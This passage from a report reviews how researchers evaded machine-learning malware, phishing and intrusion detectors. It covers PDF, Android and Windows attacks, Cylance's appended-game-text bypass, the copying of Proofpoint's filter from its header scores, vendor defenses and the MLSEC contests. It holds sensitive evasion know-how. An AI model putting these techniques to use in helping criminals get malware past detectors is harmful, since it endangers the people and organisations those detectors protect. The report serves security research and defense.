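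An attack used on a large scale is also hard to keep secret. Berlin argued that computing an adversarial example is easy, and that it is harder to build a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermark, or shared feature that gives them away. The VirusTotal uploads had one, since all the copies had the same compile time (when the program was built). Tools sold to criminals attract attention too. ATLAS includes one called ProKYC, a deepfake program for passing the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges, but none of its first 64 case studies describes one that computes adversarial examples against malware or phishing detectors.

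Suppose that attackers carry out *N* computed attacks and that each has the same small chance *r* of being recognized and published. The chance that none is published is (1 − *r*)^*N*. If *r* were one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, that chance would be about 5 percent for 3,000 attacks and about 95 percent for 50. The lack of documented cases is therefore good evidence against the prediction that such attacks would become typical, unless *r* is far smaller than this, but poor evidence that none have occurred. The evidence is weakest for attacks by states, which can use a technique against a single target and then abandon it, leaving analysts perhaps one file to examine.

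## Laboratory attacks on malware and intrusion detectors

Forecasters had almost no incidents to go on, so they relied on laboratory results when they predicted that criminals would try to evade machine-learning detectors. Between 2016 and 2018, three research teams took malware that a detector already caught and used automated search to find changes that would get it past the detector. They attacked detectors for PDF documents, Android apps and Windows programs, with different amounts of access to each. Their main targets were all research models of the time, so the success rates don't describe current detectors.

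### Evolving malicious PDFs

A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) wrote a program that made 48 copies of a malicious PDF and changed a few objects at random in each. It could delete an object, replace it or insert another beside it, taking new objects from three harmless PDFs. It then submitted the copies to the detector, kept those with the best scores and changed them again, for up to 20 generations. The attacker had black-box access but saw a numerical score for every copy, which showed whether the changes were getting closer to evading the detector.

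Random changes often break a file, so Xu and colleagues opened the copies in a sandbox with an old version of Adobe's PDF reader and compared the internet addresses each copy tried to contact with those of the original. A copy that had stopped contacting them got the lowest possible rank, and the program replaced it. The researchers began with 10,980 malicious PDFs and kept the 500 that showed malicious behavior in the sandbox and that both target detectors caught.

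One target was a copy of PDFrate, in which 1,000 decision trees vote on features such as the number of fonts and the file size. The other was Hidost, which checks whether a file contains any of 6,087 paths through its tree of objects. Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion. It is the nonlinear model from the 2013 test that Biggio and Roli recalled.

The program found a working evasive version of each of the 500 files for both detectors. On one desktop computer, this took just under six days for PDFrate and about two for Hidost. The sandbox took up most of that time. It could check 1,000 copies an hour, so the search needed, on average, fewer than 300 checks per file for PDFrate and about 100 for Hidost. Lowd and Meek needed far more queries, tens of thousands, to find the best words for spam.

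The detectors failed because they had learned to recognize habits of malware authors that are unrelated to the harm a file does. People who write malicious PDFs seldom include text, so few of the malicious files contained fonts, and PDFrate treated a lack of fonts as suspicious. Inserting harmless pages added fonts, which in one example lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. For 155 of the files, inserting a single page was enough to evade detection.

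Xu and colleagues also gave each detector the files that had evaded the other. Versions made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 original files, but versions made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. Practicing on one detector may therefore not help an attacker evade another. The attack also assumes that the detector's owner doesn't respond to the submissions, which is realistic if the attacker can test a copy offline but much less so if every attempt goes to the vendor's cloud.

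### Adding features to Android apps

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used gradients instead of random changes. They knew of no public neural network that detected malware from static features, so they trained their own on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. DREBIN describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks to use the camera or contains a particular web address. Their best network classified about 98 percent of apps correctly and missed about 7 percent of the malware.

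The attacker had white-box access and so needed no queries. At each step the algorithm calculated the gradient and added the missing feature that would move the app furthest toward "harmless". It stopped when the network classified the app as harmless or after 20 additions. It never removed a feature, because that might break the app, and it added only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it requests. Depending on the network's design, between 35 and 84 percent of the malware that the network had detected before the changes now evaded it, after 10 to 18 additions on average.

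Grosse and colleagues did not build or run any of the altered apps. They argued that an extra line in the manifest cannot interfere with the code. In their tests, detectors with fewer features were usually easier to fool. When they trained a network on manifest features alone, the attack succeeded up to 99 percent of the time, because the attacker could add to every kind of feature the network used.

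### One permission, in the features and in the app

Suppose the gradient shows that a malicious calculator app would look more harmless if it requested permission to use the camera. The attacker can change that feature from 0 to 1 by adding one line to the app's manifest, which is easy and leaves the malware working. But Pierazzi and colleagues object that a clean-up tool can remove permissions that no code uses, which changes the feature back to 0.

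To keep the permission, the attacker has to add code that uses the camera. That code will switch on several other features, since DREBIN lists the permissions an app requests separately from those its code uses, and has another group of features for suspicious system calls. The code also has to run without crashing or doing anything the victim would notice, and an analyst who opens the app may wonder why a calculator needs a camera.

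If an app has features *x* and the attacker calculates a change *d*, the edited app has features *x + d + e*, where *e* is the side effects of the edit. The attack works only if the detector's score, *f(x + d + e)*, is below the threshold *t*. Grosse and colleagues kept *e* at zero by adding only features that need a single line of text, which are also the features that a clean-up tool can most easily remove.

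Pierazzi and colleagues disguised malicious apps through software transplantation, taking working code from harmless apps and implanting it in the malicious ones. In tests on a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the method evaded both the standard DREBIN detector and a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Such work was rare at the time. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years, only about 40 focused on malware, and many of those changed only the features a detector uses as input, not the programs themselves.

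### An agent that alters Windows programs

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) gave the attacker the least information in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker knows nothing about the detector except its verdict, malicious or harmless. Brundage and colleagues cited this program in their forecast.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and gradually learns to favor those that earn rewards. Here each game began with one malicious Windows file. The agent chose a change from a short list, such as renaming a section of the file, adding bytes at the end, listing an imported function that the program never uses, or packing the file. If the detector then classified the file as harmless, the agent received a reward of 10 and the game ended. Otherwise it received nothing and could try again, up to ten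 times. The detector was a set of decision trees that the researchers had trained on 100,000 files, with a threshold that caught about 90 percent of malware and raised false alarms on about 1 percent of harmless files.

The team trained four agents, each on a different collection of malware and with up to 50,000 changes, and therefore up to 50,000 queries. They tested each agent on 200 files it had never seen and compared it with a program that picked changes at random from the same list.

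| Malware | Evasion by the trained agent | Evasion by random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a virus family | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, adware | 19% | 18% |

A gap of three percentage points on 200 files is six files, which chance could easily produce, so the 50,000 queries had gained the attacker very little. Packing was the change that most often worked in three of the four collections, for both the agent and the random program, and malware authors had been packing their files for years. The agent did tend to need fewer changes per file.

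The changes also reduced detection by real products. On VirusTotal, 54 of 65 products detected a typical file from the mixed collection before it was altered, compared with 26 after the agent's changes and 16 after random ones. Anderson and colleagues warn that VirusTotal doesn't run vendors' complete products, so the drop would probably be smaller on a customer's computer.

They had assumed that every change on the list was safe, so they didn't check the modified files in a sandbox. When they later ran ten of the evasive files, two didn't work. One problem was the table of functions that a program imports from Windows. Adding a function to this table changes only a number or two in the features, but in a real file the editing tool has to rebuild the table, and some programs contain code that refers directly to places in the old one. Malware authors also break the rules of the file format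 on purpose, which causes problems for editing tools. If eight in ten evasive files typically work, the agent's best result falls from 24 percent to about 19 percent, though ten files are too few to be sure.

The researchers then added 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the detector's training data, and the same agent's success rate fell from 12 to 8 percent. They cautioned that the retrained detector may simply have learned to recognize their editing tool, which left distinctive marks in every file it touched.

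### What less access costs the attacker

The three teams attacked different kinds of file under different rules, so their rates are hard to compare. A study from McAfee, whose staff had predicted in 2017 that criminals would copy detectors and practice on the copies, allows a cleaner comparison. In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) did this to one of the company's own detectors, a neural network that counts how often a program calls each of 491 Windows functions. They allowed the attack only to add calls, and tested it on 28,874 malicious programs with progressively less knowledge of the detector.

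An attacker with the full model cut the share of malware detected to 9.9 percent by adding 12 kinds of function call. Adding the same number at random had no such effect. The next attacker knew the 491 features but not the model, and trained a surrogate on 57,170 other files. Changing only two features, chosen using the surrogate, lowered the real model's detection rate to 14.7 percent. The last attacker knew that the detector used function calls but not how it converted the counts into feature values, and the real model still detected 69.5 percent. It had detected about 88 percent of unaltered malware in another test, so this attack lowered detection by less than 20 points.

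In practice, knowing how the detector represents a file mattered much more than having its trained parameters, because an attacker can train a surrogate model on public samples, but a vendor's exact choice of features is harder to guess.

| What the attacker could see | Attack | Malware that got through | Check that it still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Grosse and colleagues, Android | 35–84% | None |
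| Whole model | Huang and colleagues, Windows | 90% | None |
| Exact features only | Huang and colleagues, Windows | 85% | None |
| Type of features only | Huang and colleagues, Windows | 30% | None |
| A score for each file | Xu and colleagues, PDF | 100% | Sandbox |
| A verdict for each file | Anderson and colleagues, Windows | 10–24% | Ten files run, eight worked |

The rates don't fall steadily down the table because the attacks differ in more than access. Xu and colleagues saw only scores but did better than Grosse and colleagues, who had the whole model. However, Xu and colleagues' program could make many changes, 354 in the longest successful sequence, while Grosse and colleagues stopped at 20 and Anderson and colleagues at ten.

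An attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts can also do far better than 24 percent. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) used the same 500 PDFs and two detectors as Xu and colleagues, but without any scores. The method keeps changing a file at random and counts the steps until the detector stops flagging it and the steps until the file stops working. It uses those counts in place of a score to identify promising files. According to Anderson and colleagues, it got every file through. However, it needs a great many queries, and a vendor could notice hundreds of near-identical files arriving, which the experiment didn't account for.

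Apart from one live trial, Huang and colleagues changed the numbers given to the detector, not the programs themselves. In the trial, a security researcher added copies of one function call to the source code of a malicious program. The detector's confidence that the program was malicious fell from 98.43 percent to 88.88 percent with one copy and to zero with eight. Malware authors have their own source code, so they could do the same if they knew which call to add.

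Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, trained a network that reads a program's raw bytes on as much data as a vendor would use, and found some earlier attacks less effective than first reported. *MERLIN* (2022), another reinforcement-learning attack on Windows detectors, did much better than the attack by Anderson and colleagues. One learning method got 67 percent of files past the model published with EMBER. Another got 74 percent past that model and 70 percent past a well-known commercial antivirus product. The signatures in Ponte and colleagues' pipeline later stopped most attacks of this kind.

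### Network intrusion detectors

A malware author can buy an antivirus product and test files against it at home, but an intruder can't do the same with a company's network intrusion detector, which monitors traffic entering and leaving the company's computers. The detector groups packets into connections and calculates features of each one, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent each way, which a model uses to score the connection.

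elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined what an attacker would need to evade such a model. They first circulated the paper in 2023 and revised it in March 2026, after reviewing attack research from 2022 onward. Their first objection is that attackers can't see the verdicts, because alerts go to the company's security staff. Some papers get around this by assuming that the attacker has already gained control of the detector. But anyone with that much control, they argue, could find a working change by trial and error and would have no use for gradients.

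The features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Features that describe the replies depend on the victim's computer. Others can take only a few values, such as a flag that is either on or off. If an attacker changes a length in a packet's header without changing the packet to match, the receiving computer discards the packet. Most published attacks ignore these constraints and edit the list of features directly, which an outsider can't access.

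elShehaby and Matrawy found three approaches that might work, and a problem with each:

- **Blind changes.** In 2024 Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi had infected computers add between 1 and 100 random bytes to some packets, with no knowledge of the detector. This is easy and keeps the traffic valid, but it works unevenly and can make an attack easier to detect.
- **Indirect signs.** In 2025 Ennaji and colleagues inferred a detector's behavior from response times, processor load and dropped packets. These signs vary with ordinary network conditions, and collecting them takes a long stay inside the network, which raises the risk of discovery.
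- **A surrogate model.** In 2023 Debicha and colleagues trained their own detector and changed only the duration, packet count and byte count of traffic from hijacked computers. They assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data, which an outsider would hardly ever get.

Retraining creates a further problem for attackers, which elShehaby and Matrawy tested. They trained three detectors on staged traffic that Canadian researchers had recorded in 2018. They favored the attacker by giving it full knowledge of the model and letting it change features directly. They calculated the changes against one day's model, then tried the same changes after retraining the model once and twice on a mixture of old and newer traffic. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples.

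The researchers emphasize overall accuracy, but they also altered the harmless traffic in the test, which no real attacker would do. The share of malicious traffic that the detector still caught is more relevant. The table gives this share for projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient.

| Detector | No attack | Current model | One day later | Two days later |
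|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Day-old knowledge was useless against the linear model and much less useful against the simple network, where about one malicious connection in ten still got through, compared with none before the attack. Against the convolutional network, the attack mostly produced false alarms even on the first day. Three days of staged traffic can't show how much a detector in real use changes overnight, and many companies may retrain less often than daily. The researchers acknowledge that retraining does nothing against blind changes, which don't rely on knowledge of the model.

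The same two researchers published *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* in May 2026. They tested about 2,200 neural network configurations on a corrected version of the 2018 traffic, again with an attacker who knew everything about the model. Networks with more layers were easier to fool, and networks with more features generally were too. Under the largest changes the researchers allowed, the attack fooled a network with one hidden layer and 30 features less than 30 percent of the time. It fooled much deeper networks that used every feature more than half the time, even after they were trained on adversarial examples. The small network was also nearly perfect on ordinary traffic and took about a quarter as long to train as the deepest one.

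For a company that runs such a detector, this precaution takes little effort, and it guards against an attack that the researchers call "not particularly practical" in real networks. The precaution may be weaker than it looks, because the researchers credit part of the small network's strength to its activation function, the rule by which each unit responds to its input. The function they recommend has a gradient of exactly zero for negative inputs, which gives an attack less gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues largely got around a similar obstacle in their 2013 attack on PDF detectors.

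## Researchers against two commercial products: Cylance and Proofpoint, 2019

The laboratory teams mostly attacked detectors that they or other researchers had built. In 2019 two pairs of security researchers attacked commercial products, Cylance's antivirus program and Proofpoint's email filter.

### Text from a game

BlackBerry had bought Cylance earlier that year for $1.4 billion. Cylance promoted its product by saying that its model could recognize malware nobody had written yet. In a test Cylance commissioned, a 2015 version of the product caught malware that first appeared in 2016 and 2018. Ryan Permeh, the company's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that Cylance retrained its models only about every six months (*Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'*, 2019).

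Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber, bought a copy of Cylance's product and took it apart. They published their account, *Cylance, I Kill You!*, on July 18, 2019. The product's log recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. A copy of Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from Windows computers, scored −852 after they changed one byte. They then found the model inside the product and a way to run the product's scoring code on any file, which gave them access to the model's internals and let them make unlimited queries that Cylance would never see.

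The product converted each program into 7,000 features. For instance, it compared the file's date stamp with 3,523 date ranges, and each range raised or lowered particular features. Three matrix multiplications reduced the 7,000 numbers to 256, then to another 256, and finally to one score. A list of exceptions could overrule that score. The list contained profiles of a few dozen program families, and a file whose features were close enough to a profile got the verdict Cylance had assigned to that family. Ashkenazy and Zini assumed that Cylance had added the list to correct mistakes in the main model.

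The researchers considered making malware resemble a program on the list, but gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. Text looked easier to exploit, because the product searched a table for every piece of readable text in a file and adjusted the features whenever it found a match. The table contained only hashes, short fingerprints that can't easily be turned back into text, so the researchers couldn't tell which phrases would help. But the exceptions were named, and one had the name of a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the main model to stop it flagging the game, and that the model now treated the game's text as a sign of safety in any file.

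So they bought the game, copied the readable text from its main program and added it to the end of Mimikatz, where it did not affect how the tool worked. The score rose from −852 to 999. They cut the text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes by comparing it with the fingerprints in the table.

| Test | Average score before | Average score after | Classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common malware programs of May 2019 | not published | not published | 10 of 10 |
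| 384 malicious files, text added once | −920 | 630 | about 84% |
| The same files, text added several times | −920 | 750 | 88.5% |
| Cylance's internal test | not published | not published | 50% |

Ashkenazy and Zini also ran altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance's product, to see whether it would recognize the malware by its behavior. The product didn't block them.

The extracted model contained the matrices and the smooth functions between them, which is everything a gradient attack needs. The researchers could have calculated which features moved the score most, but they described themselves as "not AI experts" and didn't try. A gradient would have identified valuable entries in the text table, but each entry was a fingerprint, so they would still have needed text to match it. The name of a favored program gave them a large supply of matching text at once. Their method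 resembles the "good word" attacks on spam filters, except that a program can carry any amount of extra text without its user noticing.

### Cylance's fix

Skylight Cyber hadn't told Cylance before going to the press. Researchers usually give a vendor time to repair a flaw before they publish it, and Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, asked how much the omission had damaged the firm's credibility. Ashkenazy and Zini at first withheld the name of the game and the text, though.

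BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem and had corrected the scoring on its own servers by July 21. It promised new software for customers' computers within days. It disputed the word "universal", describing the trick as a way around one of several anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". Permeh had told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, though the model took precedence. The researchers' trials on virtual machines suggest that the other components would not have stopped the altered files.

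Even the 50 percent success rate that Cylance gave for the attack would be a serious problem, because the product's log showed which altered files had passed, so an attacker could discard the failures before sending anything. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note from CERT/CC, the vulnerability center at Carnegie Mellon University, gives both companies' rates and concludes that "either way" the attacker's effort would be low. An unskilled attacker could use the trick on malware written by somebody else. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, repeated the warning the next day in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

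Cylance made three changes to repair the product. It added checks to the parser, the component that reads a file and extracts its features, to detect manipulated features. It changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The parser checks are an example of the automatic clean-up that Pierazzi and colleagues say a real attack has to survive.

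CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published text and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough freedom for tampering. It based this doubt on successful attacks against image-recognition models with a similar structure, and said it knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of files hinders attackers. But Xu and colleagues had already published experiments on PDFs, and Anderson and colleagues on Windows programs. Their results support CERT/CC's doubt about the patch, although some of the altered programs no longer worked.

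Permeh and Ashkenazy disagreed about how hard a lasting fix would be. Permeh conceded that Cylance might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes of harmless files, and thought retraining would be quick. Ashkenazy pointed out that the model was biased toward games because it had been raising false alarms about them, so removing the bias could bring the false alarms back. Cylance published no false-alarm figures for the patched model, so it is unclear whether the patch had this effect.

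On September 7, Skylight Cyber reported that the trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the firm that the business edition was safe, but Skylight couldn't confirm this. The same day, at a conference in Sydney, Ashkenazy and Zini named the game and released the list of effective text. Criminals then had a published and nearly effortless way to evade a product that was still on sale. Neither CERT/CC nor MITRE ATLAS records anyone using it maliciously, but people seldom write up misses by home antivirus products. Cylance was also only about the eighth-largest company in its market, so a trick that worked only on its model was less useful to criminals than one that worked on several products.

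### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Also on September 7, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of the firm Silent Break Security gave a talk at DerbyCon, a security conference in the United States. According to the abstract of DerbyCon's *42* (2019), the talk was mainly about how red teams, the testers who attack an organization with its permission, could use machine learning themselves. Their demonstrations included an attack on Proofpoint's email filter. They published the code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019) and described its purpose as creating a "copy-cat model for abuse".

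Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it handled, the lines of technical information that email programs normally hide. Customers used the scores to see how the filter had rated a message. Outsiders could sometimes see the scores too, because a customer's mail server might include them in the error message it sent back when someone wrote to an address that didn't exist.

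Pearce and Landers collected emails together with their scores. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, they checked which of the several scores best tracked the others and chose one that ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict that score from the words in an email, ignoring word order. They could query this surrogate as often as they liked without sending any mail, and they used an algorithm to find the words that raised or lowered its score most. Some of the words that raised it were ordinary business vocabulary, and some that lowered it were typical of advertising. The researchers then wrote malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

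Lowd and Meek had needed thousands of test messages to learn what helped a message pass a spam filter, because they could see only whether each one got through. Proofpoint's headers included a numerical score for every message, which is far more informative than a yes or no. Gradients were available because the surrogate was a neural network, but neither ATLAS nor the researchers' own description mentions them. They weren't necessary, since an attacker can score a list of words one at a time on a private copy. Because the words came from a search against a model, the resulting emails fit the definition of adversarial examples better than Skylight Cyber's files do.

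### How much the copy was worth

NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker could collect scores from email headers, use them to copy the model, and learn from the copy how to write emails that received "preferable scores". It describes delivering malicious emails as the attacker's goal. MITRE ATLAS also reports that the researchers bypassed the live system undetected, but it doesn't give the number of emails delivered.

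Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes the score as an interim result that the product doesn't use directly to block spam. It says the copied engine handled only spam, while other parts of the product looked for malware. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old messages wouldn't match it. Proofpoint also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, but this is a weaker argument, since new rules don't necessarily change the words that a trained model favors. Proofpoint had an interest in making the flaw look small, but a better interim score doesn't guarantee delivery, and nobody has published evidence that the researchers' emails would have got past the whole product. Raff and colleagues similarly judged that the attack would not achieve what a real attacker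 wants.

The vulnerability's official severity score was 3.7 out of 10, or "low", because the rating counts only a minor leak of information and no damage to the filter's operation. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives a score of 4.3, or "medium", under an older scale. The vulnerability database published the entry on March 30, 2020. This appears to be the entry for a machine-learning component that Microsoft cited that October as a sign that attacks were rising. If so, a low-rated leak found by researchers was one of the few concrete items behind Microsoft's warning and the NSCAI report that relied on it.

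Proofpoint did not change the model. It recommended that customers turn on a setting that rejects mail to nonexistent addresses, so that error messages would not carry the scores back to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores from headers altogether. If they didn't, a person with a mailbox behind the filter could presumably still read the scores on incoming mail. The setting required very little of customers, whereas Raff and colleagues estimate that training a model to resist adversarial examples can take 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. Neither Proofpoint nor MITRE reports a spammer copying the model as Pearce and Landers had.

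### Hardening at other vendors

Microsoft had been making private testing harder before either case. In August 2018 Parikh, Stewart and Treit, who worked on the company's Windows antivirus, described its defenses at the Black Hat security conference. A model on the customer's computer works without an internet connection, but an attacker can privately try variants against it until one passes, which is how Skylight Cyber tested its files a year later. A model on the vendor's servers allows "no private brute forcing" because every attempt reaches the vendor, which can study it and respond before the real attack. Servers are also faster to fix. Cylance corrected its servers within three days, while copies of its home edition were still vulnerable seven weeks later.

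Microsoft also made it less useful to fool any single model. By February 2018 it was running around 30 models in parallel on its servers and updating most of them daily, according to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018). Microsoft trained the models in different ways and on different features. Another model, called a stacked ensemble, learned how much weight to give each of their scores. In a small attack, mostly on Canadian businesses, three models gave a malicious file scores between 0.06 and 0.08, close to harmless. A fourth, which used features chosen by human researchers, gave it 0.99, and the ensemble gave it 0.91 and classified it as malware.

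The team tested the ensemble by adding up to ten models that produced random scores. With all ten, the share of malware it caught fell only from 96.2 to 95.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0.87 to 0.91 percent. This is better evidence that the ensemble can withstand malfunctioning models than that it can withstand attackers. Random errors raise some scores and lower others, but an attacker's changes push scores toward "harmless", sometimes in more than one model at once, as with some of Xu and colleagues' PDFs.

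Attackers had sent Microsoft fake traffic to build up a good reputation for a digital certificate. They had "guessed major features" that its models used, such as the amount of traffic and the certificate itself, whereas the laboratory teams would have calculated them. Microsoft's team built additional models with other features and used them to remove the fake traffic from its training data.

Late in 2018 Microsoft adopted a defense that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed. It uses monotonic malware detectors, in which adding a feature to a file can raise its score but never lower it. Microsoft explained in 2019 that such a model uses only signs that a file is malicious and ignores signs that it is harmless.

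The invented detector with three features shows both the benefit and the drawback of a monotonic model. Its score was 1.5*x₁* + 2.0*x₂* − 0.4*x₃*, with a threshold of 4.0, and the attacker got the fake invoice through by adding harmless phrases, which *x₃* counts. A monotonic version drops the last term, so the invoice scores 4.5 + 1.8 = 6.3 however many phrases the attacker adds. But it also raises the scores of harmless files. An installer that uses two of the suspicious functions, has 80 percent random-looking bytes and contains ten harmless phrases scored 3.0 + 1.6 − 4.0 = 0.6 on the original detector. On the monotonic one it scores 4.6, a false alarm. If the vendor raises the threshold to 5.0 to avoid that, the detector misses malware with two suspicious functions and 90 percent random-looking bytes, which scores 4.8.

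Microsoft found that its monotonic models caught less malware overall, so it ran them alongside its other models and combined the results. It reported that one of them blocked malware that no other model had stopped, on an average of 200,000 computers a month. When Skylight Cyber published its findings, Microsoft cited the monotonic models as a defense against added game text. An attacker can still lower a monotonic model's score by removing or hiding the suspicious parts of a file.

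CrowdStrike, another security company, uses a series of automatic generators to modify known malware and trains its models on the results, much as Anderson and colleagues had retrained their detector in 2018. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* says that attacks on models had been rare but had grown enough by 2020 for MITRE to release its catalogue. The catalogue's release is poor evidence of growth in attacks, because researchers carried out most of the cases in it.

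### Did the research prevent attacks?

Perhaps criminals made little use of adversarial examples because researchers found the weaknesses first and vendors repaired them. Cylance described its own case this way, thanking researchers who "responsibly disclose vulnerabilities", though Skylight Cyber had given it no notice. Without the publication, the bias toward the game might have lasted until the next retraining or longer, and a criminal with a purchased copy and some patience could have found it. The researchers may well have prevented some attackers from exploiting it.

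The repairs are less likely to explain the general shortage of such attacks, because they covered so little and still left openings for criminals. Cylance removed one set of features, and Proofpoint advised customers about one leak. CERT/CC expected Skylight Cyber's method to work on other products that relied on machine learning. Ashkenazy and Zini thought so too, although they tested none, and TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* noted that it was unclear which other products relied on a model as heavily as Cylance's did. In 2021, researchers at Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware models without access to its internals. They knew which features it used, trained a surrogate and, according to PromptRiskDB, altered malware with a "gradient-driven algorithm". Most of the altered files evaded the real model.

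The seven weeks in which Cylance's home edition remained vulnerable are the nearest thing to a test of whether criminals were eager for such methods. The product had a known bias and a published explanation of it, which should have attracted eager criminals, but no use came to light. The test is weak because home users of a mid-sized product are not the richest targets and the exact text became public only at the end of that period.

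Microsoft's monotonic models are the best example of successful prevention, because the company adopted an academic idea before any public attack of the kind it defends against and could count the malware the models stopped. The attackers they stopped were already using simpler methods than the papers described. Microsoft's main example is LockerGoga, ransomware that hit industrial companies in early 2019 and carried a valid digital signature. Criminals often obtained the certificates for such signatures by posing as real businesses. A signature makes a file look more trustworthy to many detectors, even if the criminal knows nothing about their models.

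## Contests to evade detectors, 2019–2022

From 2019 to 2022, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) offered yearly prizes for getting malicious programs, and later phishing pages, past machine-learning detectors. Entrants could use any method that kept the programs or pages working. Most of the laboratory teams, by contrast, set out to test a particular algorithm, so their papers can't show whether an attacker with a free choice would use it.

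Hyrum Anderson suggested the contest in 2018 to Zoltan Balazs of MRG Effitas, a company that tests antivirus products. Anderson had recently published a learning agent that altered Windows malware. Balazs later moved to the security company CUJO AI, which ran the contest with Microsoft from 2020.

### The malware rounds

Each malware round used 50 malicious Windows programs. Entrants altered the programs and earned a point for every detector that each one evaded, provided it still behaved as before in a sandbox. From 2020, entrants could also submit detectors for the others to attack. A detector qualified if it flagged at most 1 percent of harmless files, caught at least 90 percent of ordinary malware and returned a result within five seconds. The organizers also began to count queries and broke ties in favor of the entrant who had used the fewest.

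| Round | Detectors | What attackers could see | Best score | Winner's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, 2019 | 3 | Whole models | 150 of 150 | Not counted |
| Malware, 2020 | 3 | Verdicts | 150 of 150 | 741 |
| Malware, 2021 | 6 | Verdicts | 196 of 300 | 600 |
| Phishing, 2021 | 7 | Scores | 70 of 70 | 320 |

In 2019 entrants could run the detectors on their own computers. Two of the three were neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, so entrants could have calculated their gradients. About 70 people registered, and 11 got a working program past at least one detector. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* lists the methods they used: adding data to the end of the file, adding sections copied from harmless programs, and packing. William Fleshman, who copied harmless sections, was the first to reach 150 points.

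Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, of the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, reached the same score later that day. They found editing malware "hard and boring", according to SECRET (2020), their research group's blog. So they hid each malicious program, unchanged, inside a new one that unpacked and launched it.

Apruzzese and colleagues use the 2020 round in an appendix to show that expert knowledge can defeat even detectors built with attackers in mind. In *Against All Odds*, Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) describe their detector, which won the defense prize. They expected attackers to put harmless content in parts of a file that never run, so they checked those parts for anything unusual. They left out features that are easy to fake, such as the date stamp, and included a monotonic model like Microsoft's. The detector also rejected any new file that was too similar to one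 it had already flagged. A file passed only if every component classified it as harmless.

Of all the working files that the five attackers submitted, 23 percent evaded the winning detector, 58 percent evaded Ceschin and Botacin's own entry, and 94 percent evaded a basic model that the organizers supplied. Apruzzese and colleagues report the winner's result as 77 percent of the malware stopped, but that figure averages over strong and weak attackers. The strongest, Ceschin and Botacin, evaded all three detectors with all 50 programs.

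They used their 2019 method again, with two improvements. Their own detector classified the Windows calculator as harmless with full confidence, so they made the outer program resemble the calculator. Quiring's detector still caught most of the files, apparently because it detected parts of the malware inside, so they encoded the malware to hide those parts from static analysis. They needed few queries because they could test the files on their own copies of two of the three detectors.

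The other attackers did much worse against Quiring's detector. One signed the files with home-made certificates and got 18 percent of them through. Another, whose method was close to the laboratory attacks, used a search algorithm to choose harmless content to add and got none through. Quiring and colleagues concluded that most entrants had relied on expertise in malware and given little thought to the learned model.

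The organizers first announced a different winner, Ryan Reeves, but then found that for the last five days their system had accepted files that crashed. After the correction, Balazs uploaded ten of the original programs to VirusTotal. On average, 79 percent of products flagged the originals and 62 percent flagged the winners' versions. Balazs also packed the originals into self-extracting archives with a common compression tool. This did at least as well as the prize-winning attack, with only 53 percent of products flagging the archives. He warned in CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) that such comparisons have limits.

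### A gradient attack that failed

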